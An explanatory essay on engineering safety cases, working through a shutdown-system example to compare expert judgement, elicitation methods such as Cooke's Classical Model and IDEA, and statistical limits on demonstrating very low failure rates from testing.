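# Expert judgement and probabilistic models in safety cases: when each can carry the argument

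## What is a safety case, and where do judgement and probability enter it?

In a safety case, the people responsible for a system argue step by step, from evidence, that it is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Companies write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways, oil platforms and medical devices, and regulators in many of these industries want to see one before they allow operation. "Assurance case" is the wider term. *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), by the Assurance Case Working Group of the UK's professional network for safety-critical systems (SCSC), applies it to any property that needs assurance, including security and availability.

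A safety case has at least two audiences. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby distinguish the developers, who have to explore every aspect of the system until they are satisfied it is safe, from the evaluators, who check that the developers have done so and probe a few areas in depth. Bloomfield and Rushby have spent several years working out a stricter form of safety case, and much of the vocabulary below is theirs. They also warn that a case can only organise the reasons for believing that a system is safe. Those reasons have to come from the system's design, and systems built with machine learning may lack the kind of design that could supply them.

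The practice began largely in Britain. Rushby (2015) recounts in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* that the UK nuclear industry wrote safety cases after the Windscale accident of 1957. The Robens Report of 1972 then spread to other industries the underlying idea that those who create a risk should control it, under regulations that set goals and leave the methods open. The demand for an explicit argument came in the late 1970s from engineers who had no good way to fit a computer-based reactor shutdown system into their narrative safety cases.

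### The parts of a case, on a shutdown system

Suppose, for example, that an industrial plant has a protection system that must shut it down when the temperature passes 500 degrees. The system reads several sensors, and its software sends the stop signal when any two of them exceed the limit. It rarely has to act, so engineers measure its quality by the probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when it is needed, rather than by a failure rate per hour. Say the plant's overall safety case requires this probability to be below one in a thousand, or 10⁻³, the figure that Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) use for their example in *Confidence*.

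The top-level claim of the shutdown system's case is then that the system fails on fewer than one demand in a thousand. Claims that support it are called subclaims, and an argument step connects a claim to the subclaims or evidence beneath it. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) work through a case with nearly the same structure. Their evidence is a report of random tests, selected to resemble the demands the system will meet in service, and their first attempt at the argument infers the failure probability directly from the report.

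That attempt does not survive scrutiny. A test report establishes facts about tests, and it takes a statistical theory to get from those facts to a failure probability, so they split the step in two. The wording needs repair as well. "The system passed N tests" would be true of almost any system, however unreliable, if the testers ignored the failures along the way. The subclaim has to be that the system met N successive demands without failing, and that nobody observed any other failures. Then there is the question of whether the tests themselves were any good, which needs a branch of its own. In outline the repaired case looks like this:

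```
CLAIM: the system fails on fewer than 1 demand in 1,000
  sideclaim: the statistical model is valid and correctly applied
  SUBCLAIM: N successive demands without failure, no other failures
    evidence: test report
  SUBCLAIM: the test process was sound
    sideclaim: the three points below are the only threats to it
    SUBCLAIM: the test oracle is sound
    SUBCLAIM: the test procedure is sound
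    SUBCLAIM: the tested software is the actual software
```

(The oracle is whatever means the testers use to decide whether the outcome of a test was correct.)

The sideclaims state the conditions under which a step is sound. In a case that addresses a plant's hazards one by one, the sideclaim would be that the analysts have found all of them. Logically, a sideclaim is just another premise, but *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) keeps it separate from the subclaims because such conditions are often the main source of the remaining doubt.

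A defeater is a specific doubt that, if true, would undermine a claim or a step. Some defeaters undercut the evidence. Suppose the engineers checked the oracle against the previous version of the shutdown software, and the requirements have changed a little since then. The check provides no evidence about the changed requirements, because it would have come out the same whether or not the oracle handles them correctly. Other defeaters rebut the claim outright, as a record of a missed shutdown would. Developers have to show that a defeater is mistaken, change the system or the case to remove it, or openly accept it as a residual doubt. Suppose the shutdown system tolerates one broken sensor, and past experience suggests that this is enough. The possibility that more than one sensor breaks at the same time would then be a residual doubt.

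### Three places for a probability

The one in a thousand is an internal probability because it is part of the claim and describes the system. When a decision needs an explicit reliability figure, Bloomfield and Rushby (*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, 2024) think it is best placed in the claim, because the evidence and the reliability theory can then bear on it directly.

An external probability expresses how strongly someone believes a claim. An assessor who has read the whole case might be 99% confident that the top-level claim is true and 95% confident that the oracle is sound, even though the claim about the oracle contains no number. Bloomfield and Rushby treat these figures as subjective judgements, not objective measurements, and prefer them to be reached by consensus and with rational methods.

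It is easy to read "one in a thousand, with 99% confidence" as though the second number were a formality. A short calculation, which follows the worst-case reasoning of Bloomfield and colleagues, suggests otherwise. If the claim is true, the system fails on at most 0.001 of demands. If it is false, the assessor's statement puts no limit on how bad the system is, so assume the worst, that it always fails. The assessor's probability that the system fails on the next demand could then be as high as

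0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01099

or about eleven in a thousand. Nearly all of it comes from the 1% of doubt. The assumption is deliberately harsh, and an assessor with good reason to think that even a disappointing system would usually work can replace it with a milder one. But someone has to supply that reason.

Probability can also enter indirectly, through a standard. IEC 61508, a generic international standard for the functional safety of computer-based systems, defines safety integrity levels by ranges of failure probability. For a function that is rarely needed, level *n* means an average probability of failure on demand between 10⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾ and 10⁻ⁿ. The shutdown system needs at least level 3, which runs from one in ten thousand to one in a thousand. Developers can follow the practices that the standard recommends for level 3, and an assessor can conclude from their compliance that the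 system has reached it, which gives the system a failure probability that nobody has estimated from its behaviour.

In *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra classify compliance arguments as qualitative, with only an indirect link to the property that matters. Other things being equal, they prefer a probabilistic argument to a qualitative one, and a deterministic argument such as a formal proof to either. Bloomfield and colleagues write that having experts judge a system's level from compliance lacks validation and calibration, and that the standard omits some factors that plausibly affect reliability, such as the size of the software.

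### Chance and ignorance

These probabilities express two kinds of uncertainty, which Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate with a coin. If someone tosses a fair coin 100 times, the number of heads is uncertain because of chance variation in the world, which is aleatory uncertainty. If nobody knows whether the coin is fair, the number of heads is even more uncertain. This added uncertainty is epistemic because it comes from a lack of knowledge about the world.

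Even if everyone knew that the shutdown system's probability of failure on demand was exactly one in two thousand, nobody could say whether it would fail on the next demand. That uncertainty is aleatory. In reality there is also epistemic uncertainty, because nobody knows the failure probability, whether the oracle was sound, or whether the test demands resembled those of the plant.

Bloomfield and colleagues argue that the aleatory uncertainty in software lies in the circumstances the program meets. Nobody knows beforehand which inputs will trigger a failure, or when the plant will produce them, and a probability can represent that uncertainty. It is harder to see in software because a program that fails in certain circumstances will fail every time those exact circumstances recur. For that reason, some software experts used to conclude that talk of a program's "reliability" was meaningless.

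More testing reduces only some of this uncertainty. If the oracle is sound, each further demand without a failure is evidence that the failure probability is low. If the oracle accepts wrong outcomes as right, a million further tests will pass just as the first thousand did. This is why Bloomfield and Rushby put the soundness of the tests in a separate branch, labelled epistemic, and label the branch with the test results aleatory. The distinction is a bit less tidy here than in the coin example. Chance decided which demands came up in the tests, but the uncertainty that remains afterwards is the testers' ignorance of the true failure probability.

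Bloomfield and Rushby mention a plausible way to combine internal and external probabilities, though they don't insist on it: treat chance only inside the claims and ignorance only in the assessor's confidence. However the two are separated, much of the uncertainty is epistemic. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues give this as the reason expert judgement will probably keep playing an important role in safety cases for software-based systems.

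### Where judgement stands

Expert judgement here means that people accept an estimate or a conclusion because they trust the person or group stating it, without a full explicit argument. In *Formalism and judgement in assurance cases*, a position paper from City University's Centre for Software Reliability in London, Strigini (2004) identifies two rather different uses of it.

One use of expert judgement is to estimate a single variable. The shutdown case may need the probability that two sensors stick at a low reading together, and the plant may have no record of that ever happening. An engineer who knows the sensors estimates the probability instead. The question is at least narrow, and later experience could in principle show the estimate to be wrong.

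The other job is to draw a conclusion from a mass of dissimilar evidence. The regulator has the test results, an automated analysis of the code, a history of the development process, records of the staff's qualifications and perhaps some operating experience with an earlier model. All of it seems relevant, and the regulator must use it to decide whether the system may operate. Often no sound scientific knowledge connects this evidence to a failure probability, so an expert has to judge, for example, how much a well-run development process should count next to a thousand successful tests. That judgement substitutes for a missing theory as well as for missing data, and the expert may not be able to say what rules produced it. Strigini observes that if the expert could state the rules in full, the case would rest on those rules, which other experts could examine, and would no longer need to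 appeal to judgement.

Strigini thinks engineers rely on such judgement with too little caution, but does not propose to abolish it, since every argument needs some judgement. Even someone who checks simple arithmetic in a safety case relies on direct judgement that it is right. Demanding an argument for that, and then an argument for the argument, would lead to an endless regress. Rigour can move judgement away from the hard points, where errors are likely, to points so simple that trusting it is reasonable. In Strigini's experience, however, people who invoke "expert judgement" about a system's dependability are often using it to support the hard points.

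Every part of the shutdown case depends on judgement, including the branch that yields a number, because someone decided that the test demands were realistic and that the statistical model applied. Bloomfield and Rushby also try to put numbers on the softer branch by asking experts for probability distributions for the soundness of the oracle and the test process. They feed these into a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and their dependencies from which software can calculate probabilities. This may give much greater confidence in the top-level claim than cautious assumptions would allow. But it also introduces new defeaters, since the experts' distributions may not be valid and the same exercise may not produce them again. Bloomfield and Rushby call these defeaters "formidable" because experts can seldom credibly supply the full distributions the network needs.

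*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) divides the ways of assessing confidence in a safety case into qualitative methods, which typically rely on expert judgement and the search for defeaters, and quantitative methods, which use mathematics and statistics to produce numbers. This usual division accurately describes what assessors write down, but the quantitative methods also involve judgement.

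### Four kinds of claim

How much a safety case must rely on judgement depends partly on what it claims. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish four kinds of claim, and a single case may contain all of them. The table applies their scheme to the shutdown system.

| Kind of claim | Example | Probability inside the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | The implementation is correct with respect to its specification | None |
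| Qualitative, about chance behaviour | The new system is no less reliable than the old one | A comparison without figures |
| Quantitative, about chance behaviour | The system fails on fewer than one demand in a thousand | A failure probability |
| About confidence | There is 95% confidence that the system fails on fewer than one demand in a thousand | A failure probability and a degree of belief |

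An assessor can attach an external probability to any of the first three kinds of claim. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this redundant for a claim that already states a confidence. That seems right if the 95% covers every doubt about the case. But if it is based only on the number of successful tests, it leaves out the possibility that the oracle was unsound, and an external probability can still account for that doubt.

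Both verbal judgements and numerical estimates can mislead, and Bloomfield and Rushby give an example of each. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, decision makers interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the invasion's failure. Before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, engineers had serious concerns about how its rubber seals would behave in the cold, but had not quantified them. Managers relied instead on unjustifiably precise risk estimates that took too little account of what nobody knew. Every safety case contains some judgement, so we need to decide which of its claims may rest on judgement and which may rest on a computed probability.

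## When can expert judgement about safety be trusted?

Expert judgement is unavoidable, people tend to invoke it on the hard points, and nobody can audit reasoning that an expert has not spelled out. Some experts judge uncertain matters well and others badly, so expert status alone is no reason to trust a particular estimate. Strigini concludes that anyone who relies on an expert's judgement for a hard point should also argue that this expert is likely to be right about it. For example, anyone who uses an engineer's estimate of how often two of the shutdown system's sensors stick at the same time should also argue that this engineer's estimate is likely to be right.

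The extra argument could show that the expert has relevant experience, enough of it for the kind of claim being made, and a record of accurate judgement in similar circumstances. Strigini finds that assurance cases seldom contain such an argument, and doubts that it would hold up in many important applications. The engineer's figure may still be accurate, just as a badly documented system may turn out to be very dependable, but nobody could have known that beforehand.

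Requiring evidence of an expert's track record could start an endless regress, since someone has to judge that the record is relevant. The argument has to stop at some direct judgement, preferably one that people can make reliably. Anyone can count how many of an engineer's past estimates turned out right, but hardly anyone can tell by inspection whether two sensors will stick at the same time once in ten thousand years. The difficult step is deciding whether the past estimates are similar enough to the new one for the record to apply.

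### Where an expert's advantage could come from

*Forecasts or fortune-telling* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) reviews research from several disciplines to find out whether experts estimate the risk of major accidents better than other people do. It points out that "expert" can mean either a person whose opinion gets extra weight because of qualifications and experience, or a person whose forecasts are unusually accurate. Anyone who relies on expert judgement in a safety case assumes that qualified people also forecast accurately.

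Estimating a risk is like guessing the number of marbles in a jar. If there are 250, a guess of 240 is more accurate than a guess of 230. A person can also give a range, such as 240 to 260, and say how likely it is to contain the true number. They are well calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often they are right. Someone whose 90% ranges contain the true number only half the time is badly overconfident.

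Experts could have an advantage because they have information others lack, understand the causes at work, or are good at forecasting in general.

An expert's private information helps when past data are a good guide to the future. In an experiment that Rae and Alexander cite, Wright asked insurance underwriters and lay people about death rates in the population, which underwriters use in their work. The underwriters did only slightly better. In other research, experts had no advantage when nobody could know the answer until after the estimate. Major accidents are rare, and past ones may have happened at plants unlike the one being assessed. An expert who relies on them may be more confident than a lay person without being more accurate.

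Long experience does not necessarily help either. People become skilled at a task by finding out how well they did, but an engineer who estimates that a tank will rupture once in ten thousand years may never find out whether the estimate was accurate. Rae and Alexander think that an expert who states a probability in this position is in practice endorsing the design and the process behind it. They apply this to safety-critical systems generally, arguing that nobody could ever demonstrate the low failure rates that standards such as IEC 61508 set as targets. Their view seems right for accidents that nobody can rehearse, but it goes too far for the shutdown system, where engineers could learn a good deal about a target of one in a thousand from a few thousand realistic tests.

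Causal knowledge is a more promising basis for trusting an expert. A structural engineer can calculate whether a new kind of beam will carry its load, even with no failure record for it. Rae and Alexander also mention short-term weather forecasting and the modelling of fires and explosions. They think the expert's advantage is greatest when a model needs only a few physical laws from one field, and smallest when nobody is sure what belongs in the model. On the shutdown system, an engineer could use physical laws to work out how a layer of dirt on a sensor slows its response, but not whether a technician will miscalibrate both sensors on the same afternoon.

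Some people seem to forecast well in general. A large forecasting competition identified "superforecasters", whose success correlated with cognitive ability, consistent use of probabilities, commitment and frequent discussion with other forecasters. But the questions were mostly about news events, especially politics, so Rae and Alexander could not rule out that the superforecasters simply knew more about current affairs.

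In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues examined forecasts of up to 25 years made by specialists and generalists in 1988 and 1997. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. The researchers admit that the samples were small and the measure of expertise was crude. They also deliberately avoided common and extremely rare kinds of events, choosing those with rates of change between 5% and 25% over 25 years. The result therefore gives little reason to trust an expert's estimate of a one-in-a-thousand chance.

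Rae and Alexander conclude that expert judgement plausibly deserves special standing, but only about well-understood local causal mechanisms. That would include an engineer's judgement about the dirty sensor, but not the same engineer's estimate of the whole plant's yearly chance of a major accident. Some researchers doubt that experts have an advantage even on causal mechanisms. Armstrong, whom Rae and Alexander cite, suggests that a little knowledge of a field helps a forecaster but that further expertise adds no accuracy.

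### How the wording of a question affects the answer

Experts make the same kinds of errors as lay people, especially when a question takes them beyond what they know. One is anchoring, in which people start from an initial figure and adjust it too little. If someone asks an expert for the hourly risk of death in a car and then on a motorbike, the two answers will probably be closer together than the real figures. In a safety case, the anchor may be an early guess. Strigini thinks it plausible that such guesses become reference points in negotiations about the case, and that people then revise them too slowly when experience contradicts them. Decision makers may become more confident in an estimate than the technical experts who produced it.

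Expressing probabilities in words instead of numbers creates a different problem, since people differ widely in what they mean by phrases such as "medium likelihood". Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff evaluated a plan to land a force of Cuban exiles in Cuba. Their evaluation, which appears in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1961–1963, Volume X, Cuba*, lists serious weaknesses. Success would depend on a sizeable popular uprising or substantial follow-on forces, and the Chiefs had only second- and third-hand reports of how well the exiles could fight. They nevertheless concluded that the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success", and decision makers interpreted "fair chance" differently.

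Two readers can both accept that conclusion and still disagree about whether to invade if one takes "fair" to mean "fairly good" and the other takes it to mean "not hopeless". Stating the chance as a number would have exposed the disagreement, but it would not have made the second-hand reports any better.

Some biases in expert judgement have simple remedies. Rae and Alexander recommend asking for upper and lower limits instead of starting with a best estimate, which reduces anchoring on that estimate. They also suggest letting experts find information themselves, because people give too much weight to whatever a briefing describes in most detail. Strigini notes that people judge probabilities much better when they can count events than when they reason about abstract probabilities. An analyst might therefore ask in how many of 10,000 plant-years both sensors would stick.

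The length of time a judgement covers also matters. Tetlock and colleagues note that people tend to underestimate how fast a repeated risk adds up. If an event has a 1% chance each year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one occurrence in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

The evidence on training is more mixed. Rae and Alexander report that practice questions with feedback can reduce systematic errors and overconfidence. But in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, Martin and Mandel (2025) tried two training regimes, including one that gave people a score after every trial, and neither improved calibration.

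### How an elicitation works

Elicitation is a formal procedure for obtaining and combining experts' estimates. In the Delphi method, experts answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously. A facilitator then shows them the group's answers, and they can revise their own. This repeats for a few rounds, originally to reach consensus. Hanea, McBride and colleagues warn in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* that the answers may converge without becoming more accurate. Improvement seems to depend on the experts seeing one another's reasons as well as their numbers. Because the experts never talk directly, they may also keep misunderstanding a question.

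The IDEA protocol, which Hanea and colleagues tested, adds a conversation. The name stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate:

1. Each expert looks into the question alone and gives a lower limit, an upper limit and then a best estimate.
2. The experts see one another's answers and discuss them with the help of a facilitator. They compare evidence and settle what the question means, but they do not try to agree on an answer.
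3. Each expert gives a second, anonymous set of estimates.
4. The analyst combines the second estimates mathematically, for instance by taking their average.

The anonymous second estimate is there to protect people from pressure to agree with a dominant colleague.

Hanea and colleagues used the protocol in a four-year forecasting tournament on world events, with 150 participants and 155 questions. Most participants who changed their answers after discussion became more accurate. However, no control group answered twice without discussion, so second thoughts alone might explain the improvement. Participants who commented and shared material more often had better scores, which could mean that discussion helps or that diligent people both discuss more and forecast better.

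Cooke's Classical Model tests experts on questions from their field, usually about ten or more, to which the analyst knows the answers and the experts do not. Calleo (2026) sets out the calculation in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*. For each question, an expert usually gives three values, chosen so that the expert sees a 5% chance that the truth lies below the lowest, a 50% chance that it lies below the middle one and a 95% chance that it lies below the highest.

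The three values divide the scale into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers should fall into them. The table applies this to 20 test questions and two invented experts.

| | Below the lowest value | Lowest to middle | Middle to highest | Above the highest value | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | |
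| Expert A | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0.62 |
| Expert B | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0.006 |

To get the score, the analyst first computes

T = 2N × Σ s ln(s/p)

where N is the number of questions, s is the share of true answers that fell into a bin, p is the share that should have, and the sum runs over the four bins. T is zero for a perfect match and grows as the match gets worse. The calibration score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance. Expert A's 90% ranges caught 16 of the 20 true answers, which could easily be bad luck. Expert B's caught only 12, which would be very bad luck indeed.

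An expert could avoid overconfidence by giving very wide ranges, so the method bases each expert's weight on the calibration score multiplied by an information score, which is higher when the expert's probabilities are more concentrated. If A and B were equally informative, A would get about a hundred times B's weight, and still about fifty times if B were twice as informative. Experts below a cut-off get no weight, and the analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined panel the best score on the test questions. In practice, one or two experts often get almost all the weight.

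Most experts do badly on this test. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) analysed 49 studies with 530 experts, and about three-quarters of the experts scored below 0.05. Their earlier working paper, *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (2019), is a little more encouraging, since most panels contained one or two experts who passed. The panels included some on safety, such as the errors of air traffic controllers and flight crews, airport safety and underground cast-iron gas lines.

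These scores may be too harsh, because the calculation treats the test questions as independent, and often they are not. Calleo describes a panel on political violence in which eight of the 21 questions asked for the number of terrorist attacks in different regions in 2016. An unexpected worldwide surge would have thrown off all eight answers, even for a well-calibrated expert. In three studies with related questions like these, Calleo estimates that sets of 18 to 21 questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. In a larger collection of 45 studies, 75.1% of 453 experts scored below 0.05. If every study effectively had only half as many questions, 52.5% would still score below 0.05, so related questions probably do not account for all of the overconfidence.

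Good test questions take a lot of work to prepare, but reputation, confidence and agreement with colleagues seem to be unreliable substitutes. Cooke writes in the magazine Resources that good expert forecasting does not correlate with citations or status. In the tournament, Hanea and colleagues found no correlation, significant at the 5% level, between how narrow people's ranges were and how accurate or well calibrated they were. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) compared 40 panels and found that the experts who agreed most with their colleagues about the ranges tended to have better scores when the panel as a whole was well calibrated, but worse scores when it was badly calibrated.

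### Why averaging helps, and how much

The simplest way to use several experts is to average their estimates. Suppose the two sensors would stick together in 4 of every 10,000 plant-years. One engineer says 2 and another says 8, so their errors are 2 and 4, or 3 on average. The average of their estimates is 5, which is wrong by 1. The errors partly cancel because the estimates lie on either side of the truth, which Rae and Alexander call bracketing.

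Now suppose the engineers say 6 and 8. Their errors are again 2 and 4, but the average estimate is 7, which is wrong by 3. Averaging has gained nothing over picking one of the engineers at random. It has not lost anything either, and this is true in general:

|average estimate − truth| ≤ average of |estimate − truth|

If the experts' estimates are all too high or all too low, the error of their average equals the average of their errors. It would then be better to use the best expert's estimate, but nobody knows beforehand who the best expert is, or whether the whole panel is biased in one direction. Engineers who trained in the same way and read the same literature may well share a bias.

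The inequality guarantees only that averaging does no worse than picking an expert at random. In the experiments that Rae and Alexander cite, combining forecasts always helped and often beat the best individual. But across the 40 panels, Cooke found that averaging the experts' middle values was only slightly better than choosing an expert at random. A few enormous errors dominated the results, including a panel average that missed a very small true value by eight orders of magnitude. Safety cases contain many such small values. If one engineer estimates one in a thousand and another estimates one in a hundred thousand, the average is about one in two thousand, and the more optimistic estimate has hardly affected it.

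Analysts can often do better by combining experts' whole probability distributions than by averaging their limits or middle values. Suppose one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging the limits gives 5 to 6, which neither expert believes. Averaging the distributions gives a wide range with some probability near each expert's answer, which better reflects what the panel knows. In one panel, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 raw ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of their middle values was 533, while the middle value of the combined distribution was close to 200.

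Cooke and colleagues report a similar pattern over 570 predictions. Typical errors from averaging the middle values were 1.46 times as large as those from combining the distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as those from combining them with performance weights. Performance weights therefore reduced the typical error by a further factor of only about 1.13 (1.65/1.46), which suggests that most of the gain came from asking experts for ranges and combining them as distributions.

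There is less evidence that more elaborate ways of combining opinions work. Rae and Alexander cite a review that found over thirty papers on maritime accidents in which researchers fed expert opinions into Bayesian networks. Most of those papers suggest that the method is more objective and reduces bias, but none gives evidence that it is more accurate. Splitting a risk into parts, as analysts do when they feed expert estimates into fault trees, can let errors cancel, but the split itself may be wrong.

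### Do test questions predict performance on the real one?

Weighting experts by their performance on test questions makes sense only if people who do well on those questions also do well on the question that matters. Bolger and Rowe see no good reason to believe that they do. According to Rae and Alexander's account of this argument, the test questions largely measure how well people express uncertainty in probabilities. Someone who knows little about reactors but gives suitably wide ranges could therefore get more weight than a reactor specialist whose estimates are closer to the truth but whose ranges are too narrow.

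Cooke answers that the weights are meant to reward calibration, and he sees no reason why good calibration on the test questions should not carry over to other questions. The published reply to Bolger and Rowe, *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), also objects that they did not use extensive public data on experts' performance.

The early evidence for performance weights was weaker than it looked. Panels with performance weights scored higher than panels with equal weights in 44 of 45 studies, but *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) identifies two problems with that comparison. The panels were scored with the same combination of calibration and information that had determined the weights, and on the same test questions.

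Cooke and colleagues have since addressed the reuse of questions by setting the weights on about 80% of a study's test questions and scoring the panel on the rest. They repeated this for the different ways of dividing the questions (there are 45 ways to hold back two questions out of ten). Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies because they produced more informative distributions. Equally weighted panels were somewhat better calibrated, with an average score of 0.54 against 0.43, so a regulator who mainly fears false confidence might reasonably prefer equal weights.

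These results still rely on the Classical Model's own scoring. *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* compares five measures of accuracy, and performance weights do better on four of them, so the choice of measure probably doesn't fully explain these results.

With so few test questions, the weights can also be unstable. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 questions, analysts could choose the 13 questions that set the weights in 560 ways. Only eight experts ever received any weight, and for seven of them it ranged from none to all of the weight, depending on the questions chosen. Cooke and colleagues accept that their results support the method in general and not any particular set of weights.

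The researchers also tested whether differences between experts are just luck. For each study, they randomly reassigned the panel's answers to each question among imaginary experts, and repeated this 1,000 times. If only luck separated the experts, the real panel's average calibration score should land in the top 5% of the shuffled results in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20. The researchers estimate that luck could still account for the differences in roughly a fifth of the panels, but some experts do seem to be consistently better calibrated than others.

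Cooke and collaborators produced much of this favourable evidence, and results from elsewhere are more modest. Hanea and colleagues tried Cooke's weights on one group in their tournament. The weights did slightly better than equal weights, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Chimeric forecasting* (2022) compares the two kinds of weights on forecasts of COVID-19 in the United States. Performance weights helped when computer models forecast deaths, but equal weights mostly did about as well when people made the forecasts.

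Calleo simulated expert panels and found that performance weights without a cut-off reduced errors on new questions by 13% to 19% compared with equal weights. With the usual optimised cut-off, the weights reduced errors little or not at all. Even the better result offers only limited support for performance weights, because the simulated experts kept the same biases on the new questions, and Bolger and Rowe doubt that real experts do.

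In a second contribution to the dispute, *There is Data, and then there is Data*, Bolger and Rowe (2015) maintain that only experiments can settle whether unequal weights are useful. Their objection still has some force, because the questions that Cooke and colleagues held back were also test questions, whose answers somebody already knew. The shuffling test makes it hard to believe that good calibration is just luck, but it does not show how far good calibration extends beyond the kind of question tested.

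Expert judgement is especially hard to check in safety, where the events that matter are often rare. Twenty test questions can show that an expert's 90% ranges contain the true value only 60% of the time. But checking whether events the expert calls one-in-a-thousand really happen that often would take thousands of such estimates with known outcomes. Panels estimating the risk of a catastrophe from AI face the same difficulty, as would a panel of language models.

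For the sensors, an analyst could write test questions from maintenance records, such as how many sensors drifted by more than five degrees last year or how long the average sensor lasted. If the engineer's ranges do well on twenty of these questions, the safety case can cite the result, which is the sort of record Strigini asks for. The result would support the engineer's range for how often a single sensor sticks, provided that sticking is not too rare. The chance that two stick together depends on whether they share a cause of failure, and the twenty questions did not test the engineer's knowledge of that. The engineer would have to identify the possible common causes and explain how they work, so that other engineers could check the explanation.

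## How much failure-free operation does a probability claim need?

Nobody can collect thousands of outcomes for an expert's estimates of rare accidents, but engineers can put a shutdown system through thousands of tests. Suppose the system fails on each demand with probability *p*, and one demand has no influence on the next. It handles one demand correctly with probability 1 − p, two in a row with probability (1 − p)², and *n* in a row with probability

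(1 − p)ⁿ

A system with p equal to 0.001 just misses the target of p below 0.001. It would get through 1,000 demands without a failure about 37% of the time, so a failure-free run of that length is weak evidence. The system would get through 2,995 demands only 5% of the time, and a worse system would do so even less often. An engineer who has seen 2,995 demands without a failure can therefore claim with 95% confidence that p is below 0.001. For 99% confidence, the engineer would need to see 4,603.

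For small p, the required number of failure-free demands is about 3/p at 95% confidence and 4.6/p at 99%. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% therefore requires about 50% more tests. Making p ten times smaller at the same confidence requires ten times as many.

The 95% means that an inadequate system would fail the test at least 95% of the time. It is not the probability that this system is good enough, which also depends on how plausible that was before testing.

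Many good systems would also fail the test. A system that fails on one demand in 2,000, half the claimed rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 demands without failure. To have a 95% chance of passing, a system would have to fail on no more than about one demand in 58,000. Engineers can reduce the risk of rejecting a good system by deciding beforehand to allow one failure, but they then need about 4,740 demands to support the same claim.

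### From demands to hours

For systems that work continuously, engineers state reliability as a failure rate per hour. If the rate is a constant λ, the chance of *t* hours without a failure is e^(−λt), so 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than λ takes about 3/λ failure-free hours. A claim of one failure in a billion hours needs about three billion failure-free hours, or 340,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would need about 340 years.

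Civil aviation uses this figure, 10⁻⁹ per hour, for catastrophic failures. It is less extreme than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a system with this failure rate would have about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and that it is probably one of many systems on each aircraft.

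Littlewood and Strigini prefer to ask how long the system will keep working, given what the testers have seen. For an observer who starts from a special kind of complete ignorance about the failure rate, the chance of surviving another t hours after t₀ hours without a failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the system has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure and about a 9% chance of running another 10,000. Someone who wants a 50% chance of a billion more failure-free hours must first observe a billion. Strong prior belief can shorten the test, but someone must justify that belief.

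Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a similar result at NASA in the same year. They calculated how long testers should expect to wait for a single failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight.

| Copies on test | Expected wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
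| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Such systems are expensive, and Butler and Finelli thought that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

### Ways around the waiting time

Engineers usually repair the faults they find, and Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the resulting improvement in six experimental programs. In one of them, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the aircraft target after 23 repairs, but the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. The most favourable of the six programs would need 45,000 years.

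Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that often cause failures show up early. The remaining faults rarely cause failures, so they take longer to find and removing them improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

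Another idea is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and use the majority output. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a million, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But different teams may make mistakes on the same hard inputs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict.

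Testing cannot justify the assumption that versions fail independently when failure rates are very low. If each of two versions fails once in 100,000 hours and both fail together once in ten million hours, testers could run the system for a century and would probably never see a joint failure. If they concluded that the versions were independent, they would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of several hundred.

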